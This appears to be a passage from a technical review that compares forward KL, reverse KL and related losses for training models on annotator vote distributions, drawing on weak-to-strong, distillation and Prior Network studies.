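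Yao and colleagues also tested reverse cross-entropy, −Σ q log p, which did at least as well as ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12 combinations. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) presents it as more robust to uncertain supervision because its gradient does not fade as the student's predictions approach its supervisor's. This property is a serious defect when the model should reproduce the spread of annotators' labels. Reverse cross-entropy lacks the entropy term that keeps the model from collapsing under reverse KL. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the loss is 0.90 when the model matches p and 0.51 when it predicts the majority label alone. Reverse cross-entropy can erase disagreement and still do well on this task because accuracy depends only on which reply the model prefers.

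#### Added label noise

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) compares seven losses with and without noise added to the labels. Without added noise, the losses performed about equally, with a slight advantage for reverse KL and the Jeffreys divergence. As noise rose from 10% to 40%, cross-entropy became much worse, while reverse KL and several other losses often declined less. The Hellinger distance, which is symmetric and compares the square roots of probabilities, was the most robust, so resistance to noise is not a reason to choose reverse KL in particular.

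*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) found a smaller effect when training models on feedback from a noisy expert. On an arithmetic task without noise, mixtures weighted towards forward KL learned fastest. With a noise level of 0.2, mixtures weighted towards reverse KL learned slightly faster, but every mixture eventually reached perfect accuracy.

### Rare votes as mistakes or minority views

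These results apply to human votes only if the rare votes are mostly mistakes. Suppose everyone agrees on the right label for a set of similar items, but 5% of votes are misclicks. Each item has ten votes, and researchers add 0.01 to each label's count. A model that makes one prediction for all the items gives the wrong label a probability of about 5% under forward KL and 0.7% under reverse KL.

If the 5% instead hold a sincere minority view, reverse KL removes that view just as thoroughly. With the same smoothing, a 30% minority would fall only to 26%, so reverse KL mainly filters out rare labels.

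Reverse KL also fails to filter out an error when most annotators make it. For the sentence pair about the townsfolk of Salisbury, Jiang and de Marneffe traced annotators' preference for entailment to the words the two sentences share. Reverse KL would tend to strengthen that preference. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and a weak model's biases.

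### Distillation results that favor forward KL

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 546 million parameters to match one with 1.82 billion, then measured the smaller model's cross-entropy on real text, where lower is better. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes the correct response, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities without that response in its own prompt.

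| Test | Measure | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busbridge and colleagues, web text | Cross-entropy | 2.42 | 2.70 |
| Zhu and colleagues, recent news | Accuracy | 38.00% | 11.00% |
| Zhu and colleagues, tool use | Accuracy | 66.30% | 55.67% |

A difference of 0.28 in cross-entropy means that the forward-KL student gave the actual next token about a third more probability on average (geometric mean). This is the most relevant of the three results because it comes from scoring a predicted distribution against observed outcomes, as one would score a model against votes. But it covers only one pair of models, and adjusting the reverse-KL student's temperature might have reduced the difference.

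A related experiment by Busbridge and colleagues shows that a good teacher's small probabilities are worth learning. When they kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens out of about 32,000, cross-entropy rose by 0.11. Adding ordinary training on the real next token brought cross-entropy back to within 0.01 of its value with all the tokens.

Zhu and colleagues' news questions concern events after the model's training data ends, so the model's initial accuracy was close to zero. The gap between forward and reverse KL was much smaller on tool use, where the model began at 34%. This fits the theory, since reverse KL is slow to raise a probability that starts near zero. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) suggests the same mechanism for its finding that forward KL did better when useful supervision was limited to the first few tokens. Both directions seemed to work after the student had some ordinary fine-tuning.

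The 27-point result on 400 news questions is too large to be due to chance. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so its gap is about ten examples. Neither test measures how closely the student matched the teacher's distribution.

Zucchet and Linderman note that a 2026 self-distillation paper by Shenfeld and colleagues reports reverse KL, while its code uses forward KL. This confirmed mismatch makes it more plausible that the survey study by Huang and colleagues has a similar one.

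### Distillation results that favor reverse KL

Other distillation studies favor reverse KL because it helps a small student write better responses. These studies usually measure response quality with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between a generated response and a reference answer. The table gives average scores over each study's test sets, which are not the same in every study.

| Study | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
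|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2, 120 million parameters | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | TinyLLaMA, 1.1 billion | 25.7 | 26.9 |
| Luong and colleagues | GPT-2 Base, 0.1 billion | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| Luong and colleagues | OPT, 1.3 billion | 20.9 | 21.1 |
| Luong and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| Luong and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 25.7 | 27.3 |

Reverse KL scores higher in every row of the table, but the size of its lead depends on how researchers train the student. Both studies distilled the largest GPT-2 model into the smallest, and they share three test sets. On those three, the forward-KL students scored 19.8 in one study and 19.7 in the other, while the reverse-KL students scored 20.0 and 23.2. This three-point difference between the studies is larger than most of the gaps in the table.

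The higher scores came with less variety. Luong and colleagues found that reverse KL raised the student's average confidence from 0.75 to 0.91, above the teacher's. It also lowered diversity, measured as the share of distinct word pairs in the student's responses, from 0.755 to 0.600. Their modified version of reverse KL improved ROUGE-L further but raised diversity only to 0.622. ROUGE-L gives higher scores to responses that resemble one reference, so a student can improve its score by giving up plausible alternatives, whereas a model of annotator spread has to learn them.

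#### How confidence grows

Luong and colleagues explain the overconfidence by splitting reverse KL into two parts. Let m be the label of interest. One part compares its probability with the combined probability of all the others. The other part is

(1 − qₘ) KL(q′‖p′)

where q′ and p′ are the distributions over the other labels, rescaled to sum to one. A student can reduce this part by learning how the other labels divide, or simply by raising qₘ. Forward KL splits the same way, but its weight is 1 − pₘ, which the student cannot change.

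Suppose people split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a model can never learn which of the two minority labels is more common, so it always gives neutral a quarter of their combined probability instead of three quarters. Its best prediction for entailment is still the correct 0.60 under forward KL, but rises to 0.72 under reverse KL, so the error about the minority labels makes the model overconfident in the majority label.

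#### Learning from the student's own responses

Reverse KL is also the usual choice for on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates a response and the teacher model evaluates each token. Reverse KL is the average of log(q/p) over tokens sampled from the student, where q is the student's probability for a token and p is the teacher's, so the teacher only has to provide the probability of each token in the response. This advantage disappears with three or five labels, because a program can then compute either divergence exactly.

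In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) found that a student distilled with reverse KL had high entropy on fewer tokens than its teacher. On mathematics problems, entropy was at least 1.0 for 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. When they added forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts solved a problem rose by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the student's size. A 60/30/10 split among annotators has an entropy of 0.90, so the same rule would add forward KL for an item with that split.

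Jin and colleagues also report that reverse KL gives unstable training signals when the teacher is uncertain. In a toy example with 80 outcomes, the student's most probable outcome changed 84 times under an uncertain teacher and 7 times under a confident one. But each update used a single outcome sampled from the student's ten most probable, so the instability may come from the sampling rather than from reverse KL itself.

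On-policy methods usually combine reverse KL with training on the student's own responses, so either could be reducing the student's entropy. Zucchet and Linderman tested the two separately with small Qwen3 students. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the responses came from the student or the teacher. Training on the student's responses rather than the teacher's raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. They ran each condition once, but the pattern held for all three teachers.

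### The dispute over convergence

Wu and colleagues dispute the usual account that forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking. They concluded that the two directions differ only in how training reaches the optimum, because both have the same one, q = p. *SelecTKD* (2025) also derives this shared optimum. In Wu and colleagues' toy examples with freely adjustable logits, both losses matched the target after 200 to 250 epochs. Earlier in training, forward KL fitted the likely outcomes better, and reverse KL fitted the unlikely ones better. Language-model distillation often stops after 10 or 20 epochs, so they recommend mixing the two losses, with more weight on forward KL when the student's errors are mainly on likely tokens.

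Luong and colleagues reply that the proof assumes the student has enough capacity and that training reaches the exact optimum, and that neither holds in practice. In their toy example with 1,000 outcomes, forward and reverse KL reached similar results by epoch 300, but with 50,000 outcomes reverse KL was much faster. They describe reverse KL as suppressing unlikely tokens, while Wu and colleagues describe it as fitting them. These can be the same behavior, because a student that starts with too much probability on unlikely tokens has to lower that probability to fit them.

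The proof is correct, and so is the objection to applying it to small students. But Luong and colleagues offer weak evidence for the effect of capacity. Their example with 50,000 outcomes uses unrestricted logits, so it shows only a difference in speed, and their example of limited capacity fits a single Gaussian to two peaks. Zucchet and Linderman's simulations are a better test because they used a softmax model with shared weights, and they support the objection.

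With three to five labels, only the capacity argument still applies, and longer training would not remove that difference between forward and reverse KL.

### Predicting a distribution over label distributions

When used to train a Prior Network, forward KL blurs conflicting labels, but reverse KL does not. A Prior Network predicts the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution instead of a single label distribution, so it can separate disagreement among people from uncertainty about how they split. For example, parameters of (60, 30, 10) represent fairly high confidence that people split 60/30/10. Parameters of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) have the same average but represent great uncertainty about the split.

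In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) trained prior networks on images with one label each. They turned each label into a sharp target Dirichlet with a parameter of 101 for the given class and 1 for every other class. When similar images have different labels, these targets conflict. Forward KL averages them into a mixture with a separate peak at each class. No single Dirichlet fits this mixture well, so the network predicts a very spread-out one. Reverse KL takes a normalized geometric mean of the targets, which is a Dirichlet with a single peak.

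For images that the network cannot tell apart, with labels split 60/30/10, the results are:

| Loss | Fitted parameters | Sum of parameters | Average label distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.32, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 |
| Reverse KL | 61, 31, 11 | 103 | 0.59, 0.30, 0.11 |

When the network predicts a Dirichlet, forward KL gets even the average share of each label wrong, because it matches the average logarithm of the share instead. It would recover 60/30/10 exactly if the network predicted a label distribution directly. Reverse KL comes close to the correct split. Its high confidence depends on the value 101, which Malinin and Gales chose by hand, and not on the number of labels.

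The effect was large on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, where the error rate was 14.7% with forward KL, 7.5% with reverse KL and 8.0% for an ordinary classifier. On the simpler MNIST digits, where classes rarely overlap, the error rates were almost equal, at 0.6% with forward KL and 0.5% with reverse KL. These figures measure classification accuracy, and none of the experiments used labels from several annotators.

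The same conflict would arise in emotion recognition if three people rated a recording and a researcher turned each rating into its own sharp Dirichlet. Reverse KL would then be the better choice. But Malinin and Gales stress that forward KL is sensible when the correct target Dirichlet, or samples from it, is available for every input. They also note that ordinary cross-entropy does not have this problem with single labels. The advantage of reverse KL here comes from how they built the targets, and it does not extend to a softmax trained directly on vote shares.
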